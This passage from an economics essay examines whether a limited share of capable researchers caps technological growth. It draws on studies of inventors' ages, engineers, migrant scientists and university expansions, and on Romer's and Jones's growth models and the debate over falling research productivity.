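- **Age at first invention.** He found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age rose by 0.66 years per decade. This probably understates the trend, because anyone who started after 35 is missing from the sample.
- **Team size.** The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, an increase of 35 percent. It rose in all 36 technology categories.
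- **Specialisation.** Jones measured how often people who invented alone switched to a different field between one patent and the next. They did so less often over time.

Jones also compared fields at the same point in time. Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge worked in larger teams and specialised more, but they were no older when they started. Jones argues that people avoid fields that demand more years of study for the same income, so fields with more knowledge have to divide it among more specialists.

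The trend is similar among the most successful scientists. In *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?* (2010), Jones reports that Nobel Prize winners did their prize-winning work when they were almost six years older at the end of the 20th century than at its beginning. About half of the increase occurred because the scientific population aged, and the rest because people in their twenties and early thirties made fewer major discoveries. Prize winners also got their PhDs about four years later in life.

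Knowledge doesn't always become harder to master, however. While quantum mechanics was being developed in the first decades of the 20th century, physicists finished their PhDs and made great discoveries at younger ages than before, although these ages kept rising in other fields. A new theory can make it unnecessary to learn much of the older material.

Some of the delay may also come from a shortage of permanent jobs rather than from how much there is to learn. In the American life sciences, the share of PhDs who still held a temporary research post three or four years after their degree rose from 6 percent in 1973 to 29 percent in 1995. Romer attributes the worsening job market to research grants that paid for more PhD students without creating more permanent jobs for them. To the extent that young scientists are waiting for jobs, better hiring could bring them into independent research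 sooner.

### How fast can organisations absorb newcomers?

Trained people also need someone to show them what to do. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that this limits how fast a firm can expand. New managers must learn how the firm works from experienced ones, who have less time for other work while they teach. According to a summary of the argument in slides posted by Organizations and Markets (2009), the amount of work the experienced managers can plan therefore limits how many people the firm can usefully hire in the next period. Once the newcomers have settled in, the experienced managers have time to plan another expansion.

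A firm that ignores the limit becomes less efficient, so well-run firms tend to grow more slowly after a period of fast growth. Economists call this the Penrose effect, and *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* studies it among Japanese firms in American industries.

The limit applies to a firm's rate of growth, not its final size. If each manager can train one newcomer every two years, the number of managers can double every two years, or grow by 41 percent a year, as long as the firm has work for them.

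A similar limit must apply to research across an economy, because experienced researchers train new ones. If each of them trained one new researcher every ten years, their number could grow by 7.2 percent a year, before subtracting retirements. A firm can get around the limit by hiring from competitors, but an economy can do so only through immigration. However, much of what a researcher needs to know is the same in every laboratory, whereas Penrose's managers have to learn how one particular firm works.

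Past expansions are a better guide to the limit than this arithmetic. The long growth of science that Price described and China's recent expansion were both well above 3.5 percent a year. Organisations can evidently absorb researchers at that pace for decades, though technology won't necessarily advance at the same rate.

### Which limits would last?

A fixed training lag has no effect on the long-run growth rate. Suppose the number of people who start training rises by 3 percent a year. If training takes ten years longer, the researchers who finish in a given year will come from a group that started ten years earlier, so there will be about 26 percent fewer of them. But the number of researchers will still grow by 3 percent a year. A shortage of university places that a country eventually fixes also reduces the number of researchers without changing its long-run growth rate.

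The burden of knowledge is different because it keeps increasing. If a research career lasts from 30 to 65 and starts 0.66 years later each decade, it shrinks by about 0.2 percent a year. This loss is small; at that pace, training would take about 500 years to use up the whole career. The growth of teams could matter more. Between 1975 and 1999, inventors per patent grew by about 1.2 percent a year. If the average patent was worth no more in 1999 than in 1975, the number of inventors had to grow by 1.2 percent a year just to maintain the pace of invention. Larger teams may well produce better inventions, in which case the true loss is smaller.

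Together these two effects would cancel a little less than half of the roughly 3 percent annual growth in the world's number of researchers. In Jones's model, a growing population can keep technology advancing even though each innovator contributes less. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the burden would become much more serious, because nothing would make up for the decline in what each researcher achieves.

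## Do more engineers bring faster technological progress?

Countries with many engineers tend to be rich, but growing industries also hire engineers, so growth may be the cause. Better evidence comes from cases where the supply of technical people changed for a reason other than growth, such as a new university or a wave of refugees. If invention or income then rises where these people are and not elsewhere, they probably caused the rise.

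### Mechanics in industrialising Britain

James Watt wrote that the main obstacle to building steam engines was "always smith-work". Engines and spinning machines needed precise metal parts, and few workers could make them. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) compared England's 41 counties to test whether the supply of these workers determined where industry grew. They estimated how many mechanics and toolmakers each county had trained in the 1790s by counting the men in these trades who were in their sixties at the 1851 census, grouped by county of birth.

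In a county with 10 percent more mechanics, the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831 was about 20 percent higher. Gloucestershire, for example, dominated the woollen industry in the mid-18th century but had few mechanics, and it lost its lead to West Yorkshire. High wages held the textile industry back, while literacy, banks and nearness to coal explained very little.

The mills might have attracted the mechanics, rather than the other way round. Kelly and colleagues therefore looked at the fees that watchmakers charged their apprentices between 1750 and 1780, when industrialisation had barely begun. Fees were lower where skilled metalworkers were plentiful, because more masters competed for apprentices. The fees served as an instrument, a variable that predicts the supply of skill but should have no other effect on textile employment. Using only the differences in skill that the fees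 predicted, Kelly and colleagues found that 10 percent more mechanics meant a textile share about 35 percent higher. This estimate is much less precise than the first, but it gives no sign that the link arose because mills attracted mechanics.

Mechanical skill had no such effect in shoemaking, woodworking and other trades whose methods hardly changed. This suggests that the measure reflects more than a county's general prosperity, which would probably have predicted employment in those trades too. Mechanical skill also had no effect in metalworking, which stayed close to coal and in districts that had built up their own skills since the 16th century.

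However, the north gained partly at the south's expense. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, prices rose by about 50 percent, while wages rose by 80 to 90 percent in industrial counties but only 15 to 25 percent in agricultural ones. After inflation, wages rose by 20 to 27 percent in the industrial counties and fell by 17 to 23 percent in the agricultural ones, and the national average hardly changed. The supply of mechanics seems to have determined where industry grew, but we can't tell from these comparisons how much it added to national growth.

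Britain's supply of mechanics could also grow with demand. Ben Zeev, Mokyr and van der Beek found in *Flexible Supply of Apprenticeship in the British Industrial Revolution* that growing trades could quickly attract more apprentices.

### People who invented for a living

How inventors worked may have mattered as much as how many there were. In *The Rise of the Engineer*, Hanlon (2022; published in the Economic Journal in 2025) traced the occupations of British patent holders. Engineers held almost no patents before 1760, about 10 percent of all patents in 1800–10 and just under 30 percent by the 1860s. They produced more patents each than any other group of inventors, and better ones by several measures. They also patented in more categories of technology, an average of 2.5 compared with 1.4 for textile manufacturers.

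Civil engineering changed in a similar way. About three-quarters of Britain's major projects before 1760 went to someone who had never overseen one, compared with about 35 percent between 1760 and 1830.

Many of the new engineers had started out as carpenters, millwrights or watchmakers. Britain therefore seems to have got more invention from people it already had by letting them specialise in it. In the hypothesis's terms, research intensity rose, while the capable share may not have changed.

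Hanlon also found that engineers' share of patents in France did not rise sharply between 1791 and 1843. He suggests this may help explain why Britain pulled ahead, and he offers a model in which full-time inventors move an economy from slow to fast growth.

The evidence for that last step is weak. Fouka, in a discussion of *The Rise of the Engineer*, points out that total innovation in the two countries was not very different. She also asks whether "engineer" was just a label for any productive inventor of the time. Hanlon partly answers this with evidence that the same people patented more after they began calling themselves engineers. But success might have led them to adopt the title, and he doesn't test whether the new profession raised national growth.

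### Engineers and later income in the Americas

Around 1900, Argentina and Chile were about as rich as Denmark and Sweden, but they had far fewer engineers and later fell behind. *Engineering Growth* (Valencia Caicedo and Maloney, 2020) estimates how many engineers each country had trained at home. Germany had about 250 for every 100,000 male workers, the northern United States about 160, the American South about 60 and the average Latin American country fewer than 20.

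These countries differed in many other ways, so the two economists also compared about 1,900 US counties. They counted the engineers in each county using the 1880 census and compared those numbers with household income in 2000. Counties with one standard deviation more engineers, a fairly typical difference between counties, had incomes 10 to 15 percent higher. This held after they accounted for literacy, railways, manufacturing, and the numbers of lawyers and physicians.

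Their instrument was the distance to the nearest land-grant college. An 1862 federal law created these colleges, which went on to train most American engineers. Local demand for engineers had little influence on where the colleges were built. The instrument gave an estimate of about 11 percent. But a college can enrich its surroundings in other ways, such as through the agricultural research that land-grant colleges also did, so engineers may not account for the whole effect.

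The engineers seem to have helped mainly by putting other people's inventions to use, since only about 15 percent of their effect on income came through local patents. Chile's copper industry is an example of what could happen without engineers. As mining came to depend on new methods, Chile's share of the world market fell from 40 percent to less than 4 percent by 1911. American firms then bought many of the mines and brought in their own technology, and output grew fivefold between 1912 and 1926.

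Maloney and Valencia Caicedo (2022) attribute about a quarter of the income divergence within the Americas to differences in the number of engineers. That effect is large, but it built up slowly. An income gap of 10 to 15 percent after 120 years means that growth differed by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Much of that extra growth was probably catch-up rather than the result of new invention.

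### More places at university

Finland opened three technical universities in the second half of the 20th century. In *Education and Invention* (2016), Toivanen and Väänänen estimate that these universities increased the number of US patents by Finnish inventors by 20 percent. They used distance to the nearest technical university as an instrument, because people who grow up near one are more likely to study engineering for reasons unrelated to their talent.

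Toivanen and Väänänen found that a simple comparison of people with and without engineering degrees understated the effect of the degree on patenting. If engineers patented more only because they were more able to begin with, the comparison would have overstated the effect. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone capable of invention was already studying engineering. However, families who live near a university may differ from others in ways that also affect invention, and patent counts don't measure the patents' value.

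The benefits may continue into the next generation. *Parental Education and Invention*, a study of 1.45 million Finns and their parents, found that a parent's master's degree made a child considerably more likely to become an inventor.

The results from Italy are less encouraging. A 1961 reform let students with technical diplomas take university degrees in science and engineering. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2020), in *Scientific Education and Innovation*, followed these students' careers. The degrees changed the kinds of inventions they patented and helped them reach senior positions, where they were more involved in innovation. But some of the higher achievers used their degrees to enter jobs that had little to do with patenting. A country that trains twice as many engineers therefore can't count on twice as many inventions, even if the new graduates are just as able. The study is about individual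 careers, so it can't show how the reform affected Italy's growth.

### Scientists who crossed borders

Migration can change the number of researchers much faster than a new university can. After the Nazis came to power in 1933, many Jewish chemists fled Germany for the United States. In *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* (2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patents in the refugees' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the refugees' fields and stayed high into the 1950s, according to the NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

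The refugees might have moved into fields that were about to boom anyway. To check, the economists used dismissed chemists' pre-1933 fields as an instrument and again found a substantial increase.

Most of the increase came from researchers who entered these fields, rather than from higher output by those already there. A small number of outstanding chemists apparently gave many others something useful to work on, which supports the view that exceptional people matter out of proportion to their numbers. But some of the newcomers would probably have invented something else, so total American invention must have risen by much less than 31 percent.

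The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the 1990s had a very different result. More than 1,000 left after the Soviet Union collapsed, and about 30 percent of them settled in the United States, according to the NBER's 2012 summary of research by Borjas and Doran. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet research with those whose work did not. The first group became less productive and wrote fewer outstanding papers. Some moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The Soviet mathematicians made up for the loss, but the study found no evidence that they greatly increased the total amount of mathematics.

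A likely explanation is that the number of university posts and the space in leading journals hardly grew, so newcomers could succeed only by displacing someone else. This counts against the view that more researchers automatically bring more progress, but it doesn't support a talent limit either, because American mathematics received a sudden supply of highly talented people and couldn't make full use of it. The measure may also miss some of the benefit, because better papers could have replaced worse ones without changing the total.

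Skilled workers who moved to American cities seem to have added more than they displaced. Peri, Shih and Sparber (2015), in *STEM Workers, H-1B Visas, and Productivity in US Cities*, studied 219 cities between 1990 and 2010. The H-1B is a temporary visa for skilled workers introduced in 1990, and changes in the programme affected some cities more than others. The economists predicted each city's intake from the number of foreign scientists and engineers living there in 1980. Where visas brought in more foreign scientists and engineers, wages rose significantly for American-born graduates and by less for people without degrees.

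In the 2014 working paper, Peri and colleagues concluded that these workers had raised TFP growth in the average city. Of the studies of migration and education here, this comes closest to measuring technological growth, but it used a model to infer productivity from wages and employment. A city that already attracted foreign engineers in 1980 may also have been well placed to benefit from the computer boom, regardless of visa changes. And if employers moved there from other cities, part of the gain came at those cities' expense.

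### Engineers and lawyers

Trained people contribute to technology only if they choose to work on it. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, argue that the most talented people could succeed in many careers and tend to choose the one that pays them best. That career may create wealth, or it may mostly capture wealth that someone else created, which economists call rent seeking. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier, for example, earned his living mainly as a tax collector. The economists suspected that US productivity growth was slow partly because talented Americans were going into law and finance.

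"The Allocation of Talent: Implications for Growth" compared the shares of college students studying engineering and law in 91 countries in 1970 with growth in output per person from 1970 to 1985. An extra 10 percentage points of students in engineering, enough to roughly double the average share, went with growth 0.5 percentage points a year faster. An extra 10 points in law went with growth 0.3 points a year slower, although that result could easily be due to chance. Among the 55 countries with more than 10,000 college students, the link with engineering was more than twice as strong.

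Other differences between countries may explain most of this link. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and sent more children to primary school. When Murphy and colleagues accounted for such differences, the effect of engineering disappeared in the full set of countries and fell by more than half in the 55 larger ones. They warn against reading the figures as cause and effect. The sample also includes many poor countries, so part of the growth was catch-up.

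Their theory is more interesting for the hypothesis, because it contains a true talent ceiling. In the basic model, each generation inherits the best technology of the generation before, and progress depends on a single person:

technology now = technology one generation ago × ability of the ablest entrepreneur

Suppose technological growth depends only on the most capable entrepreneur, who can improve technology by 50 percent over a 30-year generation, or 1.4 percent a year. If she becomes a lawyer and the next most capable entrepreneur can improve it by only 40 percent, growth falls to 1.1 percent a year and stays there for as long as people like her keep choosing law. Adding a million engineers of ordinary ability would not raise it.

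The ceiling follows from assuming that ability has a fixed maximum and that only the best person's improvement counts. The second assumption is clearly unrealistic, since one person's better engine and another's better vaccine both add to what an economy can produce. If improvements add up, the number of capable people matters as well as the ability of the best one. Murphy and colleagues meant the model to show why career choices matter, and they don't estimate the maximum, which could as easily be 10 percent a year as 3.5.

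### From local gains to a national growth rate

Apart from the comparison of engineers and lawyers, these studies mostly measure differences in patents, jobs or income between people, places or fields. Adding these up doesn't give the national effect. They overstate it if those who gained drew people or business away from the rest, as seems to have happened in England and in American mathematics, and understate it if the rest also benefited, for example because mills in one county sold cheaper cloth to all the others. A national expansion would also raise researchers' pay, as Goolsbee found for defence spending, while a single city can recruit from elsewhere with much less effect on pay.

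Even if the Finnish result applied to a whole frontier economy, raising technological growth from 1 percent a year to 3.5 percent would take about seven successive expansions, each increasing patents by 20 percent. This assumes that growth rises in proportion to the number of patents, so the first expansion would raise it to 1.2 percent. In a semi-endogenous model, each expansion would raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

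These studies measure what happened when places with plenty of unused talent gained some more technical people, so they don't show a talent ceiling. A ceiling would be a point beyond which adding people, even with proper training and useful work to do, no longer speeds up progress. To find it, economists would have to study a frontier economy that had already put most of its capable people into research, and no such economy has existed.

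Most of these studies found that the extra people helped. This supports the premise that progress depends on how many capable people work on it, at least when their jobs let them invent or apply new technology. It also means that these places had not yet reached a talent limit, because training more mechanics or engineers would have achieved very little if 18th-century England or 20th-century Finland had already been using all its talent.

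## Does growth theory give a maximum rate set by the number of researchers?

Studies of counties and colleges can show that engineers help, but estimating how fast a whole economy can grow with a given number of researchers requires a model. Modern growth models start from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. Chad Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, concludes that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. Since people find the ideas, income per person also depends on how many people are looking for them.

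Fully endogenous and semi-endogenous growth models differ on whether ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The answer determines whether a limited share of capable people could hold growth near 3.5 percent a year or would eventually bring it far lower.

### A ceiling in Romer's model

Paul Romer's 1990 model, which contributed to his Nobel Prize in 2018, is the classic fully endogenous model. Write A for the level of technology and R for the number of researchers. Then:

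growth rate of A = δ × R

The constant δ is the amount each researcher adds to the growth rate. According to *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), Romer knew that a larger stock of knowledge might make discovery harder, but he saw no sign of it in recent history.

Suppose 1 percent of workers do research and technology grows by 1 percent a year, which is close to the American figures. If 3.5 percent of workers are capable of research and all of them do it, technology will grow by 3.5 percent a year. It can't grow faster, because no capable workers are left to recruit. This is probably the most direct way to derive the hypothesis from a standard model.

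But the result depends heavily on which workers we count. Ideas cross borders, and as Jones points out, nobody believes Singapore or Luxembourg grows only because of its own researchers. Worldwide, researchers made up about 0.26 percent of workers in 2018. If they were enough for 1 percent growth a year, a capable share of 3.5 percent would allow more than 13 percent.

The ceiling would also rise as the workforce grew, because growth in Romer's model depends on the number of researchers, not their share of the workforce. If the workforce grew by 1 percent a year and the capable share stayed the same, a ceiling of 3.5 percent would rise to 7 percent after 70 years.

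### What changes if ideas get harder to find

Jones proposed a semi-endogenous model in 1995. In his 2022 version, the equation for technology is:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The parameter λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the growth rate. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls to an eighth when technology doubles. If β is 0 and λ is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, as in Romer's model.

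Technology can grow at a constant rate only if the right-hand side of the equation stays constant. Growth in R pushes it up and growth in A pulls it down, so the two effects must cancel:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

Dividing by β gives the growth rate of technology as λ/β times the growth rate of researchers. A third parameter, σ, measures how strongly output responds to technology, so output per person grows at σ times the rate of technology. The number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever, so if the population grows at a rate n, the long-run result is:

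growth rate of output per person = (λσ/β) × n = γ × n

Jones calls γ the degree of increasing returns. His benchmark value is 1/3, so if the population grows by 1 percent a year, output per person grows by about 0.3 percent. The simplest way to get this value is to set λ and σ to 1 and β to 3. Technology and output per person then grow at the same rate, which makes the examples below easier to follow.

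As in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the capable share drops out of the formula. Raising the share of workers in research from 1 to 3.5 percent would eventually multiply the level of technology by the cube root of 3.5, or about 1.5. Spread over a century, this would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, which would then return to 0.3 percent. If every country had South Korea's research intensity, the world would have about six and a half times as many researchers as in 2018, and technology would end up about 87 percent more advanced than otherwise. These large gains would raise the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate.

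If the population grows 1 percent a year, growth of 3.5 percent could last only if γ were 3.5, about ten times Jones's value. Other economists use higher values than Jones. With Erdil and Besiroglu's parameters, for example, TFP can grow as fast as the population.

Growth could in principle continue with a constant number of researchers if they kept getting better, but their productivity would have to grow exponentially. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, 20 years of it would make her about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none. The next generation, with the same 20 years, would be no more productive than she was. In 1988 the economist Robert Lucas proposed a model in which education alone sustains growth. The model requires that children whose parents have twice as much knowledge and skill learn twice as much in every hour of school, and Jones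 sees essentially no evidence that they do.

Population can grow exponentially without such an assumption because people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Jones notes that a bacterial colony that doubled every 20 minutes would weigh as much as the Earth within two days if nothing stopped it.

### What growth of 3.5 percent would take

With γ at 1/3, each percentage point of technological growth requires the number of researchers to grow by 3 percent a year. Their number has grown by roughly 3 percent a year worldwide, while American technology has advanced by about 1 percent. This match doesn't confirm the model, because Jones based his value of γ on similar data.

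Growth of 3.5 percent requires the number of researchers to grow by 10.5 percent a year, well above even the 4.7 to 7.2 percent that Price observed. If an economy already grows at 3.5 percent and its workforce grows by 1 percent a year, the share of workers in research has to rise by about 9.5 percent a year to sustain that growth. Starting from 1 percent, the share reaches 5 percent after about 17 years, 10 percent after about 24, and 100 percent after 48. If only 3.5 percent of workers are capable of research, the economy runs out of recruits after 13 years.

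If an economy starts with 1 percent growth and its number of researchers grows by 10.5 percent a year, technological growth speeds up only gradually, reaching about 2.5 percent by the time 5 percent of workers do research and 2.9 percent by the time 10 percent do. To reach 3.5 percent at once, the economy would have to multiply its number of researchers by 3.5 overnight and then still increase it by 10.5 percent a year.

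Growth declines once the share stops rising. A growth rate of 3.5 percent would fall below 2 percent within nine years, drop below 1 percent after about 30, and eventually approach 0.3 percent.

How quickly it declines depends mainly on β. Jones calculated how long growth takes to fall halfway to its long-run rate when research intensity stays constant. He assumed that this long-run rate is 1 percent a year:

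| β | Starting from 2 percent growth | Starting from 4 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 years | 112 years |
| 1 | 41 years | 22 years |
| 3 | 14 years | 7 years |
| 5 | 8 years | 4 years |

The halfway point is 1.5 percent in the first column of results and 2.5 percent in the second. Growth falls sooner from a higher starting rate because faster early progress in technology uses up the easier ideas more quickly.

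With a β of 0.2, the extra growth from a level effect could last longer than most countries have existed, which would make it practically as good as a growth effect. If β were 3, most of the extra growth from doubling a country's research workforce would disappear within a generation. The size of β therefore matters as much for the hypothesis as the choice between the two models.

### How much harder are ideas to find?

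Romer's model implies that research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, stays constant. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020) tested this for the American economy and several industries.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort across the whole economy by dividing investment in research, software and other intellectual products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 21st century, yet TFP growth stayed flat or declined. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate, the economy has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

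Dividing by pay also helps adjust for differences in talent. If the best researchers come first and later recruits earn less because they are less able, the later recruits count for less in the total. Weaker recruits therefore can't explain the fall in research productivity, as long as pay reflects ability. But the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college, which would make research effort appear to grow faster than it did. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they divided by output per person instead.

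Their best-known case is Moore's law, the steady 35 percent annual growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that rate took an 18-fold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold. The figure depends on whose research counts. The narrowest measure of the whole industry's spending gives an 8-fold rise, while counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives a 352-fold rise. The 352-fold figure is misleading because Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971 and grew enormously afterwards.

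Research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year in chips, faster than in the economy as a whole, but chips also improved much faster, by 35 percent a year. Dividing the decline by the growth gives a β of 0.2, compared with more than 3 for the economy. Each percentage point of progress therefore reduced research productivity much less in chips than elsewhere. Companies had good reason to keep adding chip researchers, even though each one contributed less to the growth rate than before.

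The results for farming and medicine are more varied:

- **Crops.** Research effort on corn seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, without any lasting acceleration in yields. Research productivity also fell for soybeans and wheat. For cotton it rose by 1.3 percent a year if research on crop protection counts, and fell if only seed research does.
- **Cancer.** In 1985, each published clinical trial went with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. But research productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas can also become easier to find for a while.

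Bloom and colleagues also studied listed companies and found that research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of their sample. This evidence is weaker than the case studies because sales can change for many reasons besides new ideas. But the case studies cover only a few fields, and the company data suggest that those fields are not unusual.

### Disputes about the measurements

Measured research productivity depends heavily on what counts as an idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues illustrate this with Moore's law in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors.

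Percentages are the right measure here because the proposed ceiling is on a percentage growth rate. Bloom and colleagues write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Their results show that the same percentage gain now takes more researchers, not that researchers have become less inventive.

Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition changes between fields. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in added years of life because life expectancy rises by a steady number of years per decade. Crop yields also rose in a straight line, but Bloom and colleagues measured them by percentage growth. If medicine is measured in percentages too, Guzey and colleagues calculate that research productivity still fell, by a factor of 1.9. Under a third definition, in which each extra year of life takes more ideas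 than the last, it rose by a factor of 1.2. We can therefore learn little about β from the medical evidence.

They also criticize TFP as a very bad measure of innovation. TFP is imperfect, but if research productivity had stayed constant, technology would have grown about 23 times as fast in the early 21st century as in the 1930s. Errors in TFP are very unlikely to hide a difference of that size.

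Newer data on patents present a more serious challenge. Fort and colleagues linked US patents to Census records on firms from 1977 onwards, including the many not listed on a stock exchange. Across all firms, both patents and breakthrough patents per dollar of research spending rose. A firm that increased its research spending by 10 percent got about 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8 percent more by the 2010s.

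Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link became stronger over time. Fort and colleagues conclude that other forces have held growth down since the early 2000s. These may include changes in competition and regulation, or firms benefiting less from each other's ideas.

If they are right, a β of 3 is probably too high, because it implies that each researcher finds fewer ideas as technology advances. But a rise in patents per researcher doesn't prove Romer right, because in his model each researcher's output of ideas grows in proportion to the stock of ideas. If output per researcher grows more slowly than the stock, β lies between 0 and 1, and constant growth still requires more and more researchers. With a β of 0.5, for example, γ would be 2, and 1 percent population growth could sustain 2 percent technological growth, which is below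 3.5 percent but far above 0.3 percent.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. Unpatented ideas may have become harder to find. Research spending in their data also tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) offer a possible explanation in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a study of American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. They estimate that the return on an extra dollar of research roughly doubled. They doubt that research productivity could have fallen by 8 to 10 percent a year without managers noticing and cutting their budgets. They argue instead that innovations now become obsolete sooner because rivals replace them. Nokia, for example, gave up on its cheap smartphones when Apple and Google produced better ones. A firm can then earn a high return on research that mostly takes business from its competitors, while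 the economy gains much less.

Differences in talent may also help explain falling research productivity. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who found that research productivity across the economy falls as more people, who differ in ability, move from production into innovation. Of the explanations for the decline, this is the closest to a talent limit. But Ekerdt and Wu find that such declines are temporary, presumably because they end once the share of people in research stops rising.

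### Could new products keep growth constant?

In the late 1990s, several economists defended constant research productivity with models in which the number of products grows with the population. Suppose the quality of each product improves in proportion to the number of researchers who work on it. An economy with 1 million researchers and 1,000 products has 1,000 researchers for each product. If the population doubles, and researchers and products double with it, each product still has 1,000 researchers, so quality improves no faster than before. The total number of researchers can therefore rise for decades without affecting growth.

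These models fit the hypothesis better than Romer's model does. Since the number of products rises with the population, growth depends on the share of people who do research. If only a fixed share of people were capable of research, the maximum growth rate would stay the same as the population grew.

In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), Jones reports that American investment in research, software and entertainment rose from about 1 percent of national output in the 1930s to more than 6 percent in recent years. If growth were proportional to this share, as the models imply, it should have risen about sixfold, but it did not. The models could still be right if the number of products grew much faster than the population, leaving fewer researchers for each product.

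Bloom and colleagues chose their case studies partly to test this possibility. Corn is a single product, and research effort on it rose many times over without a matching rise in yield growth. Research effort also rose within individual companies, and fewer than 5 percent of them had roughly constant research productivity.

Models with constant research productivity are hard to reconcile with the evidence, both for single products and for the economy as a whole. Studies of existing products would miss growth from entirely new fields, such as electric power after steam or gene editing after the semiconductor, and these fields could be the main source of growth. But if all growth came from new kinds of product, the economy would work as in Romer's original model, and the 23-fold rise in research effort should have sped up growth.

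### Where American growth came from

If lasting growth is only about 0.3 percent a year, temporary sources must account for most of the 2 percent a year by which American output per person has grown since 1950. Jones divides the total as follows:

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling per worker | 0.5 |
| Larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and capital | 0.3 |
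| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **2.0** |

Only population growth can continue indefinitely. Americans gained slightly less than one year of schooling per decade during the 20th century, and each year raised a worker's output by roughly 5 to 7 percent. But lifespan limits years of schooling, and the rise has already slowed sharply. The share of the population in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent, largely because more women took jobs. Neither that share nor the share in research can ever exceed 100 percent.

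The split between the last two sources is uncertain. Jones assumes that γ is 1/3 and that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year, so population growth contributes 0.3 points. He attributes the remaining growth in ideas to research intensity. The 0.3 points for better use of talent and capital are also a rough guess, based largely on the decline of discrimination in American occupations.

Fernald and Jones (2014) had earlier reached a similar result in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, which studied output per hour from 1950 to 2007. The number of researchers in advanced countries grew by 4.2 percent a year while the stock of ideas grew by 1.6 percent, which puts γ at 0.38. They attribute 0.4 percentage points of annual growth to population growth and 1.2 points to rising research intensity.

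This accounting also shows that growth can exceed the long-run rate in semi-endogenous theory, because the United States has grown at about six times Jones's figure for it since 1950. An economy can keep growing faster than the long-run rate as long as it still has people to educate or move into research. The highest rate it can sustain for 30 or 50 years therefore depends on how many such people remain and how fast it draws on them.

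The reserve of potential researchers is still large worldwide. Jones thinks the number of researchers could rise three- to sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop. With γ at 1/3, this would eventually raise incomes by 44 to 91 percent. If half the effect arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

In rich countries, however, research employment is growing more slowly than it used to. It grew by 3.4 percent a year in the United States from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. Semi-endogenous theory implies that if growth in research employment stayed at these lower rates, long-run economic growth would eventually fall by about a third. American TFP growth did slow, from 1.1 percent a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6 percent afterwards, according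 to Jones's 2023 paper. This coincided with the slowdown in research employment, but a single slowdown could have many other causes. Rapid hiring in China also made up for most of the lost growth in the number of researchers.

All these forecasts assume that β stays the same. Fernald and Jones warn that the past may be a poor guide, because ideas might become easier to find after some breakthrough, come in waves as new general-purpose technologies appear, or run out.

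### When the population shrinks

Long-run growth of 0.3 percent assumes that the population keeps growing by 1 percent a year. If the population stops growing and research intensity stays constant, Romer's model still gives constant growth. In the semi-endogenous model, technology keeps advancing but at a declining rate. With a β of 3, growth that starts at 1 percent a year falls to 0.25 percent after a century.

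If the population shrinks, growth falls toward zero in both models. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones gives an example in which income per person initially grows by 1 percent a year and the population falls by 1 percent a year. In Romer's model, growth falls in proportion to the population, and income per person levels off at about 2.7 times its starting value. In the semi-endogenous model, ideas also get harder to find, so income per person levels off at only 1.6 to 1.9 times its starting value. Using Jones's formulas with a β of 3, growth after 50 years would be about 0.6 percent a year in Romer's model and 0.3 percent in the semi-endogenous one.

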